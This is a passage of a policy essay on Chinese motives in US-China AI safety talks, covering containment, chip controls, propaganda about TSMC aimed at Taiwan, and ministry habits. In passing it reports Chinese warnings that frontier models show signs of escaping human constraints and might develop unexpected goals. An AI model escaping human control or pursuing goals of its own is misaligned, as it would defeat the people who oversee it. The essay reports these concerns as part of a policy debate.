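Taiwan hardly comes up. It did in an exchange about weapons on 6 August, when Global Times' website objected to an article by a former Pentagon official who had suggested that China might use advanced AI in the Taiwan Strait. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, called this a thief crying "stop thief", since the American military was already using AI in its war with Iran. Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes of International Studies summed up Beijing's agenda as "Trade, Technology, and Taiwan" in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), a collection of essays published before the May summit. Su wanted looser export controls and restraint in arms sales, but listed them as separate requests and tied neither to talks on AI.

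The officials' silence is weak evidence of what they think. Xi had agreed to the dialogue, so a spokesperson who called it a trick would have been criticising his decision, and the party keeps its frankest arguments for restricted publications. The commentators' silence on Taiwan is stronger evidence. Global Times was willing to accuse an American executive of planning a new Cold War, and it had complained about TSMC's move since 2022. If people in Beijing commonly thought that AI talks served a plan for Taiwan, someone at the paper would probably have written it.

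### Grounds for sincere belief

Chinese officials probably believe their charge that the US is trying to contain China. Officials from Xi down have made it for four years, and Sullivan heard the same complaints about technology in private as in public. Americans also keep giving them evidence for it.

On 9 September, Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of Global Times, listed several American statements from a single day in *The American Side Is Truly Anxious*. He wrote that Treasury Secretary Bessent had said nothing else would matter if China got ahead in AI, that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models, and that the deputy director of the CIA had called private Chinese companies in AI, chips and biotechnology legitimate targets for spying. Hu added that a Washington think tank close to the Pentagon had proposed considering military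 strikes on Chinese data centres if China seemed likely to reach artificial general intelligence first. He conceded that the proposal was not American policy, but thought it revealed what American strategists wanted.

Hu concluded that the two countries needed to communicate, but that China must have no illusions about Washington keeping to the rules. Someone who doubts, as he did, that an agreement would last can still want talks. The doubt is reasonable, because Bessent was the main American voice on the AI dialogue, and a Chinese negotiator who had read those remarks would have had grounds for suspicion even without considering TSMC's plants in Arizona.

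People who study or manage Chinese security policy describe a similar outlook. Chen's September essay, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". Two years earlier, Chen treated greater technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions as matters of national security, according to the summary of Chen's *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*. A ministry that thinks this way will ask how any American proposal affects the rivalry.

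Xiao Qian of Tsinghua explained in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy collection that when two governments distrust each other, each may read the other's precautions as offensive moves, and "even well-intentioned proposals for cooperation" look like competition. People who favour cooperation then seem to be conceding an advantage, so fewer of them speak up. Xiao's account applies to Washington as much as to Beijing.

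Not all Chinese scholars think in terms of a new Cold War. In *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap*, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argued that people who treat AI like nuclear weapons overlook how differently the technologies work. They also argued that the analogy treats the rivalry between China and the United States as a repeat of the American–Soviet one, which leaves out everyone else. Su and Jia wanted governance suited to AI and more cooperation on its safety. McGuire claims that Chinese strategists learned from the Soviet Union to distrust arms control. Some may have, but Su and Jia's article suggests that others question whether the Soviet case applies.

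Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested in the same National Committee on American Foreign Policy collection that Beijing was playing for time because many Chinese policymakers expected competition to intensify after the American midterm elections or after Trump left office. This is an outsider's reading, but it would explain why Beijing might attend talks politely without expecting much from them.

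None of these accounts of Chinese distrust depends on TSMC. Beijing would still worry about the chip controls, the spying, the blacklists and Bessent's remarks if the company had never moved abroad. Removing only the chip controls would make the case for distrust considerably weaker. So the containment charge probably affects how Beijing sees the AI dialogue, while the hollowing-out charge adds little.

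### A danger Beijing fears for its own reasons

Beijing does not seem to think AI risk is an American invention. If it did, it would find the talks easy to dismiss.

On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

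The essay also blames "individual countries" for making cooperation difficult, citing their repeated unilateral export controls and the small clubs they formed outside the United Nations. Qing wrote that these had lowered trust between the major powers and held up work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Washington issued its remote-access rule later the same day, so Qing must have meant earlier controls.

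Qing thought the controls were spoiling talks that the world needed, which differs from the cover claim that the talks serve the controls. Both views blame Washington, but only Qing's gives Beijing a reason to keep pursuing talks. The essay mentions neither Taiwan nor the official dialogue with the United States.

One essay may not amount to a change of policy. jacquesthibs noted that some people might read it as the journal's own view, that it did not call for slowing AI down, and that some Chinese readers took the key phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Chinese companies are not slowing down either, and Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

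The concern is older than the Shenzhen summit, though. In People's Daily's *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (2026), published in January, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said the central danger of superintelligence was that people might fail to align it with human values and then lose control of it. He added that even a small error in its goals could become catastrophic as its abilities grew. China's official AI safety framework also warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). It would be hard for Beijing to publish these warnings while believing that Americans had made the problem up.

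But Beijing's list of dangers differs from Washington's. Chen's essay names six principal risks, including threats to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). Chen worried especially about "hostile forces" using fake images and social media bots to wage "cognitive war", InternetUA reported. A Straits Times columnist argued in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing fears people using AI to tear society apart more than it fears AI acting on its own.

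This means a China more worried about AI might not be easier to talk to, contrary to the usual assumption. The United States is a natural partner if the worry is about a model that nobody can control, because it faces the same danger, but it is one of the most likely culprits if the worry is about foreign propaganda and espionage. Chen's ministry could take AI risk very seriously and, for that reason, want to tell the Americans as little as possible.

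### Bargaining for chips, and the suspicion in Washington

Beijing might also complain about containment to win concessions in exchange for dropping the complaint. The best evidence is from Geneva, where, according to the American account, Chinese officials kept returning to export controls. Before the May summit, Chinese scholars were still asking for relief from the controls. Su Liuqiang thought an agreement without it would be unbalanced. Yang Shuiqing of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wanted Washington to lift its "unreasonable" controls on chips and equipment, but did not expect a breakthrough.

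Bargaining explains Beijing's behaviour less well in 2026 than in 2024. When Washington offered the H200 chip, Beijing rationed it. Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, wrote in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy collection that Beijing hesitated partly because it feared new security vulnerabilities. Hsiao thought Beijing saw in Trump a chance to change American policy on both technology and Taiwan, but would not concede much for it because it expected Washington to go back on any deal. That expectation would give Beijing little reason to bargain over chips. It might bargain harder for chipmaking tools, which would be useful for longer and which Washington has not offered.

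Many Americans suspect that Beijing has a different reason to talk. McGuire thinks it uses safety dialogues to catch up with American technology. This suspicion grew in September 2026, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, as Castillo and Chan reported. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies used the technique.

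The accusation is weak evidence that Beijing wants talks in order to steal technology. According to Hu Xijin, the agencies said the Chinese companies had sent American models large numbers of requests to learn from them. A company that can do this does not need diplomats to collect secrets at talks in Geneva, and a safety dialogue would be a slow and closely watched way to steal technology. The risk would become real if the two sides began testing each other's models together, and Chinese analysts have the same fear about American testers.

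*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes similar suspicions on both sides. American officials worry that people in China could use advanced American models to attack US infrastructure, and Chinese leaders have the same kind of fear about their own networks. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance, and American authorities are moving towards banning Chinese models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposed that the dialogue begin with each side describing the risks it sees and how it assesses them, without trying to reach an agreement.

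That is sensible because it asks for little. If Beijing thinks Washington wants talks to slow China down, and Washington thinks Beijing wants them to speed China up, both will tell their delegates to reveal nothing. Each delegation will then find the other evasive and take that as confirmation of its suspicions. This could happen even if both governments sincerely feared AI.

### An audience in Taiwan

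The hollowing-out charge makes most sense as a message to Taiwanese voters. The Taiwan Affairs Office talks mostly about the DPP in its answers, and the rumours that Doublethink Lab traced to Chinese accounts often appeared around elections. The office's warning that America will abandon Taiwan also seems meant for people in Taiwan rather than for Americans.

Showing that the message works is much harder. Doublethink Lab's count of suspicious items measures how much Chinese accounts were spreading, not how many people changed their minds. The 2025 survey that found wide opposition to sending TSMC's advanced technology to the United States is not much better evidence, since people could oppose the transfer to keep good jobs at home, whatever they think of Washington.

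Most respondents to the same survey believed in the silicon shield, so they had evidently not accepted Beijing's message that Washington would desert them. But that belief also makes TSMC a good subject for propaganda, because Beijing can easily present the company's Arizona plants as a sign that the shield is weakening.

Measuring the effect would take repeated surveys of the same people about their trust in Washington and the messages they had seen. Even then, Beijing's influence would be hard to separate from Trump's, because his tariffs and his accusations against Taiwan's chip industry could lower trust in the United States on their own.

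If the charge is aimed at Taiwanese voters, it is a poor guide to how Chinese negotiators see the AI dialogue. Beijing can tell those voters that the United States is an unreliable ally while its own diplomats work with Washington. Chinese officials could come to believe their own propaganda, but the Chinese experts who discuss AI with Americans have so far not included TSMC in their complaints.

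### The habit of repetition

Some of the charges may reflect little more than how Chinese agencies work. In a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi objected to overstretching the concept of national security. Chen echoed the objection in September, as InternetUA noted, and in November Qing called on countries to oppose the same practice in AI. By then the Commerce Ministry had used the phrase in its protests for years. An official who uses it is following Xi's wording and may not have thought about the case at hand.

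Repetition explains well both the wording and the way different ministries keep chips and Taiwan apart. It does not explain where the line came from, since somebody had to decide that "containment" was the right word. Officials may also believe what they repeat, and one who has written the same sentence for four years may find it hard to imagine that the Americans mean anything else.

### What would tell the explanations apart

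Each explanation would be in trouble if certain things happened. Some of them already have, at least in part.

| Explanation | What would count against it | The record up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Beijing lets Americans test its most capable models, or accepts an American proposal that limits them | No public sign of either |
| Bargaining for chips | Washington offers chips and the accusations continue unchanged | Happened with the H200, though Beijing wanted only limited numbers |
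| Taiwanese voters | Chinese officials press the hollowing-out charge on Americans in private, or keep making it under a KMT president | No sign of the former; the latter must wait for Taiwan's 2028 elections |
| Routine repetition | A ministry abandons its usual script at some cost, for instance by halting the AI dialogue over a chip rule | Has not happened over chips; Beijing did halt nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan |

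The explanations mostly apply to different statements. Sincere belief fits the charge of containment, which Xi made to Biden in person. A desire to influence Taiwanese voters fits the hollowing-out charge, which comes mainly from an office that deals with Taiwan. Bargaining was probably part of China's approach in Geneva but has mattered less since. Habit explains much of the phrasing, whatever the motive.

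Beijing has taken part in the talks despite its suspicion, which may still determine what they cover. Qing recommended starting with low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust from there. Chen Qi of Tsinghua had similarly told People's Daily Online in June that the two countries could explore cooperation in "non-sensitive areas".

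A distrustful government would begin there, because a shared flood warning gives away no secrets. But such a warning would do nothing about the models Qing feared might escape human control. To deal with those, the two sides would have to discuss how their most advanced systems behave, and Washington is trying to stop Chinese companies from getting the computing power to build such systems. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked Castillo and Chan a question that neither government has answered in public: if Washington wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting frontier computing, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"
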